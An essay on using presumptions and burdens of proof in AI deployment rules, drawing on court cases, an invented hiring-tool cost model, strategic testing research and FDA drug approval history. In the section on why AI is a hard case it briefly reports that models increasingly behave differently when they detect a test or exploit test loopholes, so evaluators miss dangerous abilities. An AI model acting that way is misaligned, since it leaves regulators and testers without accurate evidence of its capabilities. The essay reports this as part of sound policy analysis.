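# Presumptions and the Burden of Proof in Decisions to Deploy AI

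## Presumptions, burdens of proof and risk classes

A presumption is a conclusion that a rule attaches to an easily checked fact, and that a decision-maker must accept until someone shows it is wrong. Courts have long used presumptions to decide cases when the evidence is insufficient, and regulators use them too. A rule that defaults to higher risk puts every product with a certain purpose into a strict class, with its testing and supervision, unless the maker shows that the product belongs in a lower one. Some rules on artificial intelligence (AI) now work this way, for instance for software that helps decide who gets a job.

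Does a default to the higher risk class improve decisions about which AI systems to deploy, and on what conditions, or does it mainly lead companies to describe their systems differently?

### How a presumption settles a case

Suppose a woman in England leaves home one morning and nobody hears from her again. Her disappearance does not change who owns her house or controls her bank account, as the explanatory notes to the *Presumption of Death Act 2013* point out, and without a death certificate the law generally treats her as alive. Her family may never find evidence either way, so the Act sets a limit. Once seven years have passed in which nobody has known her to be alive, the High Court must declare her presumed dead if someone applies. Even a judge who is "not satisfied" that she has died makes the declaration, with the end of the seven years as the date of death. Her heirs can then inherit,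 and her marriage is over.

Some default applies throughout those years. The family must treat the missing person first as alive and later as dead, although nobody knows at either time what happened. A regulator with too little evidence about a product is in the same position. If it does nothing, the default rule either allows the product on to the market or keeps it off.

Macagno and Walton (2012), in *Presumptions in Legal Argumentation*, break a presumption down into a fact, a conclusion, and a rule that allows the step from one to the other. A presumption adds no evidence; it fills a gap in the evidence and does not apply where there is no gap. In one of their examples, Florida law presumes a gift when one spouse buys property and puts it in both spouses' names. The couple in the case had signed a prenuptial agreement, which was evidence on the point, so the presumption no longer applied.

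An opponent can rebut a presumption by attacking either the fact that triggered it or the conclusion itself. Suppose a woman is presumed dead because nobody has heard from her for years. An opponent can show that she telephoned a cousin during that time, or offer direct evidence that she is alive. Similarly, an AI company can argue that its system does not do what the rule lists, or admit that it does and argue that the system is harmless anyway. The first argument often depends on how the system is described, and a company can change the description more easily than the risk.

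Some presumptions are conclusive, meaning no evidence can defeat them. Under the *Children and Young Persons Act 1933*, no child under ten in England and Wales can be guilty of an offence, however well the child understood what they were doing. Ireland's *Children Act, 2001*, as first passed, had both kinds of presumption: a conclusive one for children under 12, and a rebuttable one that children of 12 and 13 were unable to know that the act was wrong. If a risk class is conclusive, a company with a harmless product can contest only whether the product meets the description that triggers the class, so any dispute will be about that description.

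Rebuttal also differs from waiver. A company that rebuts the presumption takes its product out of the class, whereas a waiver leaves the product in the class and excuses the company from one duty, perhaps because nobody can yet carry it out. The other duties still apply, and the waiver can lapse.

### Who has to convince whom, and how firmly

The phrase "burden of proof" can mean the duty to produce evidence or the duty to persuade whoever decides. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) depended on which duty it meant. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, had claimed benefits for black lung disease. The administrative judge found the evidence on the two sides equally strong and applied a Labor Department rule that favored the claimant in such cases. The Supreme Court rejected the rule. Federal procedure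 puts the burden of proof on the party asking for an order unless a statute provides otherwise, and the justices read the phrase as the duty to persuade, which means that party loses when the evidence is equally strong.

The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the parents of a disabled boy challenged the education plan that his school district offered. The administrative judge thought the evidence was close, held that the parents had the burden of proof, and ruled for the district. After a federal court told him that the burden lay with the district, he reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The U.S. Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents and remarked that very few cases are so evenly balanced. That is probably true of disputes over school plans, which have records and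 witnesses. When a regulator has little evidence of any kind, the party with the burden will lose far more often because it lacks evidence to present.

The word "presumption" can refer to a rule that shifts only the duty to produce evidence or one that also shifts the duty to persuade. Under *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (1975), part of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption ordinarily shifts only the first. Macagno and Walton describe stronger presumptions that shift both duties, and very strong ones that also raise the level of proof. For example, anyone who wants to overturn an election return needs clear and convincing evidence. An AI company facing a weak presumption might need only one respectable test report to reopen the question, while under a strong one it would also have to persuade the decision-maker.

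The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* describes an interpretation in which each standard is a probability threshold, so an ordinary civil claim needs a probability above 0.5. For a criminal conviction, writers tend to assume 0.9 or 0.95, although courts refuse to name a figure. American law also has a middle standard, "clear and convincing evidence", and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979) shows why it can be useful. Texas wanted to confine Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. The justices thought the civil standard was too weak with so much liberty at stake. They also rejected the criminal standard, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to meet it. Risk classes can have the same problem. If the standard for leaving a class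 is too high to meet, the presumption that a system belongs there can't be rebutted in practice, even if the rules allow it.

In *Addington* the Court described a standard of proof as a way to divide the risk of error between the two sides. A regulator applying a risk class can treat a harmless system as dangerous (a false alarm) or a dangerous system as harmless (a miss). Raising the standard for rebuttal keeps more harmless systems under unnecessary duties but lets fewer dangerous systems escape them. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but with the same evidence, moving the standard reduces one only by increasing the other, and where to set it depends on which error does more harm.

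### The five parts of a presumption

Any presumption of this kind has five parts, and a rule can be strict on one part and loose on another. The table sets out the parts for the missing woman and for an invented rule about hiring software. In that rule, the provider is the firm that develops and sells the software, and the deployer is the employer that uses it.

| Part | Missing person | Invented rule on hiring tools |
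|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nobody has known the person to be alive for seven years | The tool scores or ranks job applicants |
| Duty that follows | The High Court must declare the person presumed dead | The provider must test the tool for bias, and the deployer must have someone review each rejection |
| Test for rebuttal | Evidence that someone knew the person to be alive in that time | Evidence that the tool puts no applicant at real risk of an unfair rejection |
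| Who decides on the rebuttal | The High Court | The regulator |
| Who checks that decision | An appeal court, or the High Court itself if someone asks it to change or revoke the declaration | A court, if the provider or a rejected applicant appeals |

Abbott explains in *What is the Presumption of Death Act 2013?* that the standard in the missing-person case is the balance of probabilities. The Act also includes provisions for bringing contrary evidence to light. Applicants must advertise the application, close relatives have a right to intervene, and the court can order third parties to provide information. Without these provisions, the presumption would be wrong more often, because the cousin who took the telephone call might never hear of the case.

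The last two parts are easy to neglect. If a rule lets a provider judge its own rebuttal and nobody reviews the result, the provider can leave the risk class whenever it likes. A late check may repair only some of the damage. For example, if a person declared dead by a court turns up alive, the court can revoke the declaration, but the person's marriage stays dissolved.

### Why AI is a hard case

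Evidence about an AI system is limited before its release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, find that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often behave differently when they detect a test, or exploit loopholes in it, so testers can miss a dangerous ability. Even a sound test covers only the conditions the testers set up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components of the deployed system. For example, a program that passed its tests without access to a company's payroll may get that access when an employer installs it.

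Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A default to higher risk could help, since it imposes duties early and lets a company lift them later with evidence. But it helps avoid entrenching ineffective measures only if companies have a real chance of rebutting the default.

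Developers hold most of the evidence that does exist. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies to them an argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against nuclear tests. Weeramantry reasoned that where damage may be irreversible, and the party threatening it holds the information, that party should carry the burden of proof. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise recommends that developers present "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Outsiders are badly placed to make these arguments for them. Twelve companies published safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, but *Second key update*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that outsiders have difficulty verifying those commitments.

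The parents in *Schaffer* made much the same argument about their school district and lost. The justices replied that litigants very often have to prove things the other side knows more about. They added that the law addressed this imbalance in another way, by giving parents the right to see the school's records and to have an independent evaluation at public expense if they disagreed with the school's own. A regulator with similar powers over AI developers could obtain the evidence without shifting the burden of proof.

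Weeramantry's argument is also difficult to apply here because it assumes the developer knows whether the system is dangerous. Moving the burden of proof is a good way to obtain evidence that a company has and would prefer not to disclose. If the company's own tests cannot find the danger, it has no such evidence, and the burden only determines who loses when nobody knows of the danger. Moving the burden may still be sensible where missing a danger would be terrible, but the reason is then the severity of the harm and has little to do with who holds the evidence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* concedes that safety cases for general-purpose models may not be straightforward, because the models' capabilities interact and some properties emerge only in use.

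AI systems also change after release. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, and developers can apply some of these to a model already in use. A system's use may change too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that European Union law classifies an AI agent by its application, not its architecture, so a new purpose can make a low-risk system high-risk. A correct rebuttal may therefore become wrong within months, even if nobody lied.

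### Telling a justified exit from relabelling

Many products that leave a strict risk class should leave it. The exit is justified if the risk has fallen or was low all along, but not if only the description has changed. In that case, which is called relabelling, the provider has renamed, divided or reclassified the system so that a duty no longer applies, and the people the duty protected are no safer. Relabelling is a form of evasion, as is ignoring the rule altogether.

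Courts have had to look beyond a proceeding's label before when deciding what safeguards it needs. In *Addington* the justices recalled their earlier refusal to let "civil labels and good intentions" displace the safeguards of a criminal trial in juvenile courts, where a child could lose liberty and reputation much as an adult would. Psychiatric commitment was also called a civil proceeding, but here the justices found real differences from a criminal trial. The state was not punishing anyone, and doctors and relatives would have continuing opportunities to get a mistake corrected.

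Suppose a firm sells software covered by the invented rule. The software scores each application out of 100, and an employer with 400 applicants interviews the 20 with the highest scores. If the firm wants to leave the high-risk class, it could remove the score, so that the software only books interviews for people recruiters have already chosen. The firm would then be right to leave the class, because the risk would have changed.

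The firm might also sell a hospital a version that checks whether each applicant for a nursing post is on the public register of nurses, and returns a one or a zero. That result is a kind of score, so the trigger applies. But the hospital could not lawfully hire an unregistered nurse anyway, and a recruiter can verify any result in a minute. The risk was therefore low from the beginning, provided the firm can show that the software correctly matches applicants who have changed their names.

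Or the firm could rename the score a "profile match indicator" and add a sentence to its contracts saying that recruiters make every decision. If the recruiters keep interviewing the top 20, this is relabelling. Splitting the software into one product that produces the scores and another that sorts a list by them is also relabelling if every customer buys both.

The sentence in the contract could still be true. An employer might give its recruiters time to read all 400 applications, and they might regularly choose people from far down the list. The risk would then have fallen even though the software was the same. A regulator could check this by counting, in the interview records, how many of the 20 came from outside the top 20 before and after the change. If the number went from none to one, the recruiters are still mostly following the score. But the employer keeps those records and the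 firm claims the exemption, so a regulator that hears only from the firm cannot tell whether the sentence is true.

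## When treating a system as high-risk by default pays off

Treating a class of systems as high-risk by default makes every provider in the class do some work so that a few dangerous systems get safeguards. A simple example shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose 100 firms each sell one hiring tool, and 10 of the tools are harmful. Each harmful tool does 50 units of harm without safeguards and 10 with them. Safeguards cost 2 units per tool, and rebutting the presumption costs 0.5. Each provider knows whether its own tool is harmful, but the regulator does not. The numbers are invented, and a unit could stand for any sum of money.

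### Comparing the two defaults

If the tools are treated as low-risk by default, the regulator has to look for the harmful ones. Suppose it finds 3 of the 10. The other 7 do 350 units of harm. The 3 it found still do 30 units and need safeguards costing 6, which brings the total to 386.

If the tools are instead high-risk by default and every rebuttal is truthful, the 90 harmless tools leave the high-risk class at a cost of 45 units. The 10 harmful tools stay in it, where their safeguards cost 20 units and they still do 100 units of harm, bringing the total to 165. The default does better because it also puts safeguards on the 7 harmful tools that the regulator would have missed. Those safeguards save 38 units per tool, or 266 in all, compared with the 45 units spent on rebuttals.

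Relabelling quickly reduces this advantage. Suppose k harmful tools escape the high-risk label through false rebuttals, and the regulator has stopped searching for them because it relies on the default. Each escape adds 40 units of harm and 0.5 for the rebuttal but removes 2 for safeguards, so the total becomes 165 + 38.5k. The default is still slightly better with 5 escapes, but with 6 it is worse than treating the tools as low-risk by default and searching for the harmful ones.

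| Rule | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk by default, regulator finds 3 of 10 | 7 × 50 + 3 × 12 | 386 |
| High-risk with no rebuttals allowed | 100 × 2 + 10 × 10 | 300 |
| High-risk by default, truthful rebuttals | 10 × 12 + 90 × 0.5 | 165 |
| The same, but 6 harmful tools escape | 165 + 6 × 38.5 | 396 |

A rule that allows no rebuttals wastes safeguards on 90 harmless tools. But if allowing rebuttals would let at least 4 harmful tools avoid safeguards, total losses are lower without them. Rebuttals are therefore worth allowing only if the regulator can keep most of the harmful tools from using them to avoid safeguards.

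The default also works better if the regulator keeps searching for harmful tools that escape it. If the regulator still catches 3 in 10 of the escaped tools, each escape adds about 27 units on average, and the default remains the better choice until 9 of the 10 harmful tools escape. A regulator that stops searching after adopting the default loses much of this protection.

The high-risk default can cost more than the low-risk one even when everyone is honest. If only 1 tool in 100 is harmful, the high-risk default costs 61.5 units, of which providers of the 99 harmless tools spend 49.5 on rebuttals. The low-risk default costs 38.6 on average. With 2 harmful tools, the high-risk default is already slightly better, so a trigger that brings in many harmless products can easily change which default costs less. The high-risk default can also be better when harmful tools are rare but the harm is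 severe. If the single harmful tool did ten times as much harm, with and without safeguards, the high-risk default would cost 151.5 and the low-risk one 380.6. The high-risk default also costs more if the regulator is very good at finding harmful tools. Finding 9 of the original 10 would reduce the low-risk total to 158, below the high-risk total.

These costs also imply a standard of proof. Safeguards cost 2 units and prevent 40 units of harm if a tool is harmful, so they are worth having whenever the chance that it is harmful exceeds 1 in 20. A provider that wants its tool out of the high-risk class should therefore have to make the regulator 95% sure that the tool is harmless. Under the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", a tool with a 40% chance of being harmful would leave the class, which would add 16 units of expected harm to save 2. If safeguards cost 20 units, however,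 the civil standard would be about right.

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) argues that when the government decides what someone may do in future, as with licences and drug approvals, the standard of proof should depend on the consequences of the decision as well as the likelihood of harm. Kaplow compares this to a doctor considering surgery, who asks how likely the disease is, but also what the operation would do for a sick patient and to a healthy one. For a licence, the right threshold depends on how many harmful and harmless applicants there are, how well the evidence separates them, the net gain from stopping a harmful activity, and the benefit lost by stopping a harmless one. A rule based only on whether harm is more likely than not leaves out the last two.

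### What a provider gains by relabelling

The provider of a harmful tool saves 2 units on safeguards by relabelling it and spends 0.5 on the rebuttal, so it gains 1.5 units while job applicants suffer 40 more units of harm. To deter the provider, the chance of an audit multiplied by the penalty must exceed 1.5. If the regulator audits 5% of rebuttals, the penalty must exceed 30 units, or 15 times the cost of the safeguards. The penalty is everything the provider loses when caught, including the cost of the safeguards it must then install. If audits detect only half of the relabelling in the rebuttals they check, the penalty must exceed 60 units.

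Audits could be expensive and still be worth paying for. If relabelling stops, the regulator receives 90 honest rebuttals and audits 4 or 5 of them, so each audit could cost about 49 units before the total cancelled out the default's advantage of 221 units.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive a similar condition for people who can mislead an automated scoring system. In their example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses a further 2 if caught. With a 5% chance of detection, misreporting costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant misreports. With a 40% chance, it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. Because applicants differ in how much they would lose if caught, the best audit rate may not deter all of them.

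A small chance of a huge penalty deters a would-be cheat as much as a large chance of a small one, but the two affect honest people differently because audits sometimes accuse them wrongly. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an organisation that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few audits, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more audits. Their planner audits just enough to deter cheating, since further audits would only produce more false accusations. False accusations are likely with hiring tools, because an honest provider and an auditor may disagree about whether recruiters really decide for themselves. The law also limits fines, and a small firm may be unable to pay a large one. If the most a provider can lose is 10 units, the regulator has to audit more than 15% of rebuttals.

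An audit can itself depend on the deployer's description of how it uses a system. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) models a deployer that declares how often it puts a system to each use, and an auditor who draws test cases in those proportions. Suppose an employer uses a tool half the time to book interviews, with 1% errors, and half the time to score applicants, with 10% errors. If it declares 90% booking, the auditor will expect 1.9% errors, although the true figure is 5.5%. The proposed remedy compares the declaration with the uses later observed and charges a penalty that is lowest when the declaration is accurate. This limits misstatement but doesn't eliminate it, and the regulator has to quadruple the penalty rate to halve the upper bound on the misstatement. The regulator also needs the deployer's records of actual use.

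A non-compliant provider may even pass without making a false statement. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that sees only a system's results. They prove that it can make entry unprofitable for every non-compliant provider and profitable for every compliant one exactly when the set of failing results is closed and convex. Convexity means that a random mixture of two failing systems must also fail.

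Suppose a rule requires more than 80% accuracy for men and for women. A provider has one model that is 95% accurate for men and 70% for women, and another with the figures reversed, so both fail. If the provider sends each application to one of them at random, the service is 82.5% accurate for both groups and passes, although neither model has improved. The regulator could reject every result that such a mixture can produce, but it would then also reject an honest provider whose single model is 82.5% accurate for both groups. Singh and colleagues warn that a checklist can have this weakness even if each item on it is enforceable alone.

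### Why a burden can draw out information

Under a "penalty default" rule, a court fills a gap in a contract with a term that at least one party dislikes, which gives that party a reason to reveal what it knows and agree on something else. Suppose the law let the sender of a lost parcel recover only the postage unless the sender had declared the contents. Someone posting a diamond would declare it, and the courier could take more care or charge more. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, traces the idea to Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner and notes that scholars have disagreed about which actual rules, if any, are penalty defaults.

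A high-risk default gives the provider of a harmless tool a similar reason to present evidence. What the regulator can learn from a provider's silence depends on who has the burden of proof. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) models a lawsuit in which both sides know what the evidence shows. The party with the burden presents the evidence only if it helps, and the other party presents nothing. If a defendant with the burden could easily prove that it had taken care, but offers no proof, the court can conclude that it was careless. That inference holds whether the standard of proof is 1% or 99%. Likewise, in the hiring model, providers of harmless tools truthfully rebut the presumption, leaving only the 10 harmful tools in the high-risk class. Under the low-risk default, all 100 providers would have stayed silent.

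The inference is weaker with real AI systems. Hay and Spier assume that a court sees all the evidence or none of it, because if one side leaves something out, the other supplies it. An AI provider could submit three good test results and omit a bad one, and a rejected applicant would have no way of knowing. Silence can also mislead, because a small firm with a harmless tool may accept the safeguards if it has no staff who can prepare a rebuttal.

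Hay and Spier focus mainly on the cost of evidence. They would give the burden to the party with the lower expected cost of proof, which depends on how much that party's evidence costs and how often it would have something to prove. Suppose 90% of people obey a rule and plaintiffs pay 50% more than defendants to produce evidence. The plaintiff should still have the burden, unless the facts the court already knows are at least six times as likely when the defendant has broken the rule as when the defendant has obeyed it. The trigger that places a product in a risk class is evidence of the same kind as those facts. The argument for shifting the burden is stronger when the trigger is much more common among harmful products than among harmless ones.

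The saving from shifting the burden to providers comes from what they already know. Truthful rebuttals from 90 providers of harmless tools cost 45 units. If the regulator bore the burden instead and knew which 10 tools to pursue, it could spend up to 4.5 units proving its case against each before exceeding that total. If it had to investigate all 100 tools, it could spend only 0.45 units on each. Hay and Spier draw the same contrast between a party that knows what the evidence shows and a court that must investigate every case itself.

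Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, concludes that when a dispute concerns how one party behaved, giving the burden to the other party creates the strongest incentive to behave well. This seems to count against the high-risk default, which puts the burden on the provider. The hiring model offers one possible explanation. Under the default, a provider that makes its tool harmless avoids 2 units of safeguards but spends 0.5 proving it, for a reward of 1.5. If the burden lay on a regulator that caught every harmful tool, the reward would be the full 2. If the regulator caught only 3 in 10, the expected reward would be 0.6. In this model, incentives favor leaving the burden with the regulator only if it can catch more than three-quarters of harmful tools.

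### How a test screens applicants

A harmful product can also pass an honest test by luck. If a useless product passes 5% of the time, its maker gains on average from testing it when the reward for passing is more than 20 times the cost of the trial. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) therefore proposes that regulators keep the chance that a bad product passes below the cost of the trial divided by the reward. Makers of bad products will then stay away, even if the supply of bad ideas is almost unlimited.

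The rule offers a reason why statistical tests for new products usually tolerate only a small chance of approving a useless one, often 5%, but a much larger chance of rejecting a good one. Tetenov points out that if products arrived at random and both errors were equally bad, a regulator would do better to approve whatever looked superior, even by a small margin. The strict test makes more sense when applicants know more than the regulator and can decide not to apply.

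*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a $10 million drug trial that a useless drug passes 5% of the time and an effective drug 80%. If approval brings $100 million in profit, the maker of a useless drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval brings $1 billion, the maker would gain $40 million on average, so it does. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless, although the test is as accurate as before. Lowering the pass rate for useless drugs to 0.5% would make the trial unprofitable on average for their makers again.

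How strict the test must be depends on which applicants the regulator has in mind. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, calculates that a pass rate of about 15% for useless drugs would be low enough to deter companies from testing them, given the cost of an average late-stage trial. Bates and colleagues look at cheaper trials and more profitable drugs, and are more concerned. They estimate that with a $50 million trial programme and a $10 billion profit, testing a useless drug loses money on average if two trials must both succeed, but makes $444 million on average if only one of the two must. A company that wanted to bluff would choose a cheap trial and a lucrative drug, so the average is a poor guide for a regulator that applies one standard to everyone. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits, sceptical insurers and damage to a company's reputation would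 also deter some bluffers.

A strict standard can also do harm. When the profit from approval is only five times the cost of the trial, giving useless drugs a 20% chance of passing is already enough to keep them out. Lowering that chance to 5% rejects a larger number of effective drugs without keeping out any more useless ones. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the regulator chooses a threshold by weighing the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones, knowing that firms will decide whether to apply and how many people to test.

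Companies seldom know for certain whether their product works, but *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) shows that their decision to apply still reveals something about their beliefs. The same test passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval pays twice the cost of the trial, a company that cares only about its average profit needs at least an even chance of passing, so it must think its drug at least 60% likely to work. If approval pays ten times the cost, the company needs to think its drug only about 7% likely to work, so the regulator can infer less from its application.

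A hiring tool's provider saves 2 units on safeguards if the tool passes the test, which costs 0.5 units to take. A provider that would otherwise install the safeguards therefore gains from bluffing only if its harmful tool has more than a 25% chance of passing. If the safeguards cost 10 units, that threshold would fall to 5%. A regulator that adds duties to a risk class without tightening the test for leaving it makes bluffing more attractive.

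Software providers have an advantage over drug companies because rerunning a test on a program may cost almost nothing. If a harmful tool has a 5% chance of passing a test each time, 14 independent attempts give it a better than even chance of passing at least once. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus study the related case of a researcher who tests many hypotheses at once in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*. In their model, the regulator should tighten the standard if extra hypotheses cost nothing, for instance by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of hypotheses, but need not do so if costs rise in proportion to that number. A regulator could make a similar correction for an AI provider's repeated attempts only if it knew about the failures as well as the success.

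A regulator can also pay part of the cost of testing. In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), it does this and approves a product as soon as the accumulated evidence passes a threshold. The subsidy helps small firms with good products, but it also lowers the cost of applying for firms with bad ones. If the regulator pays half, the highest pass rate for bad products that still deters those firms falls by half. Regulators can also offer a choice of contracts. Bates and colleagues let the evidence determine how much profit a company may earn, with limits set so that a company with a useless product gains nothing on average. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that a menu of contracts can make applicants reveal private information through their choice.

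### Delay, evidence after release and unknown numbers

The hiring model leaves out delay, which can change which default is better. If a provider may not sell its tool until the regulator accepts the rebuttal, employers and applicants go without 90 harmless tools in the meantime. The high-risk default loses its advantage once the loss from delay reaches about 2.5 units per harmless tool. A rule could avoid most of that loss by letting providers sell at once with safeguards, which they could remove after a successful rebuttal. Even if no provider ever made a rebuttal, the total would be 300, still below 386. Under either rule, some harmless tools might never appear because, as Kaplow notes, the cost of applying deters people who expect only a small benefit, such as a volunteer with a free program.

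Evidence that arrives after release strengthens the case for the low-risk default. Suppose each harmful tool does its damage evenly over five years, and complaints reveal the 7 missed tools after the first year. Each of the 7 does 10 units of harm in that year. Safeguards costing 2 units are then added, which limit the harm over the next four years to 8 units. The total falls from 386 to 176, only 11 units more than under the high-risk default. Waiting would be a reasonable policy if harm were this visible. But an applicant whom a tool rejects unfairly may never learn why, and so won't complain. If all 50 units of harm came in the first week and were irreversible, learning about them later would protect only the users of future tools.

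The share of tools that are harmful may be both the most important number and the hardest to find. The choice between the defaults can depend on whether 1% or 2% of tools are harmful, and few regulators could tell the difference. If 2% are harmful, a random sample of 50 tools will include no harmful ones more than a third of the time. As Tetenov describes, a strict test also deters some makers of bad products from applying, so the regulator can't tell how many bad products there would be without the test. Relabelling distorts the figures too, because when a harmful tool escapes with a false rebuttal, the regulator records it as harmless.

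## Drug approval: the maker must prove safety and effect

The United States has tried both defaults for medicines. Before 1938, a company could sell a drug without showing that it was safe. In 1937, a Tennessee firm dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and the syrup killed more than 100 people. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required makers to send the results of safety tests on any new drug to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180, the maker could sell the drug.

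Under this rule, a doubtful drug reached the market unless an official found a reason to stop it in time. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety data were thin but had no proof that the drug was dangerous. She kept sending the application back as incomplete, and each new version restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects.

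Since Congress amended the Act in 1962, makers have needed FDA approval before selling a new drug. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* recounts that the maker must show that the drug is effective as well as safe. In effect, the law presumes that a new drug is unfit for sale, and the maker must rebut that presumption for each use it wants to claim.

### What the maker has to show

Before testing the drug on people, a company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results with a plan for the trials. It may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders it to wait, so silence still counts as permission at this stage, when few people take the drug and doctors watch them closely. Early trials, often in a few dozen volunteers, look for a safe dose. Mid-stage trials look for signs that the drug works, and large late-stage trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment.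 The company then applies for approval, and FDA scientists review the results and the proposed label. Supervision continues after approval under separate rules, which the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013) describes.

The standard of proof for effectiveness is "substantial evidence", which the statute defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which it would be fair to conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims (King & Spalding, *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals*, 2026). This restricts the kind of evidence as well as its strength. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that doctors' impressions, however sincere, could not replace controlled trials. Even a thousand favorable letters from doctors would not be enough, because the patients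 might have recovered anyway. Many applications fail even though nobody has shown that the drug is dangerous or useless.

### Re-examining the drugs already on sale

The 1962 amendments also covered drugs the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. The agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess them, and expert panels began work in 1966. Their ratings, listed in an FDA rule, ran from "effective" through "probably effective" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective". The Drug Efficacy Study covered about 3,400 products with more than 16,000 claimed uses, according to agency figures in FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 undecided. Almost a third of the products it had ruled on failed, although companies had sold them for years under the earlier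 rule.

Some of the 1,051 products may have worked. The maker of an old, cheap product had little reason to pay for a trial, and missing evidence counted against the product. The study therefore counted products that lacked proof, and probably fewer than that were useless. Even so, few regulators have had as good an estimate of how many bad products a lenient default lets through.

Moving the burden did not get drugs that failed the review off the market quickly. The panel that reviewed Panalba, a pill combining two antibiotics, rated it ineffective as a fixed combination. Its maker, Upjohn, fought the FDA in court and kept selling it until 1970. A proceeding on amphetamines for obesity, with a docket number from 1979, was still waiting for a hearing when the agency updated its list of open cases after 2006. The review never reached some products. *FDA Looks to Surge Approach to Complete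 DESI Review*, from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs, explains that older drugs could stay on sale until they were reviewed. Delay costs the maker of a new drug money, but the maker of a drug already on sale earns money during the delay, even if it carries the burden of proof.

### What the stricter rule costs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen from about 40 before the amendments to about 16 after. He concluded that the amendments hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on prescription drugs. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries,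 but more in the United States. Regulation therefore probably explains part of the fall, though less than Peltzman's before-and-after comparison suggests.

The two sides also disagree about the benefit. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which is critical of the agency, reports that Peltzman found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs reaching the market fell after 1962. Peltzman inferred that buyers had already been punishing the makers of useless drugs. That is hard to reconcile with the Drug Efficacy Study, even if some of the products that failed it did work. Buyers can punish a maker only if they discover that a drug is useless, and a doctor whose patients mostly recover on their own may never find out. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* is more persuasive about rare diseases. A trial programme costs much the same however many patients will later need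 the drug, so the expense most discourages work on diseases with few patients.

A single standard of proof for all drugs may also be a mistake. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate the best standard for each of 25 deadly diseases. An earlier version with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, and rejecting a useful one leaves them with the disease. The model scores a disease's severity from 0 to 1 by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people affected. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71. The harm from medical treatment, scored the same way, averages 0.07, so rejecting a useful drug for pancreatic cancer does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. The model then finds the trial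 size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The conventional figure is 2.5% for every disease. By this calculation, that is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for diabetes, where it is about twice what it should be. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

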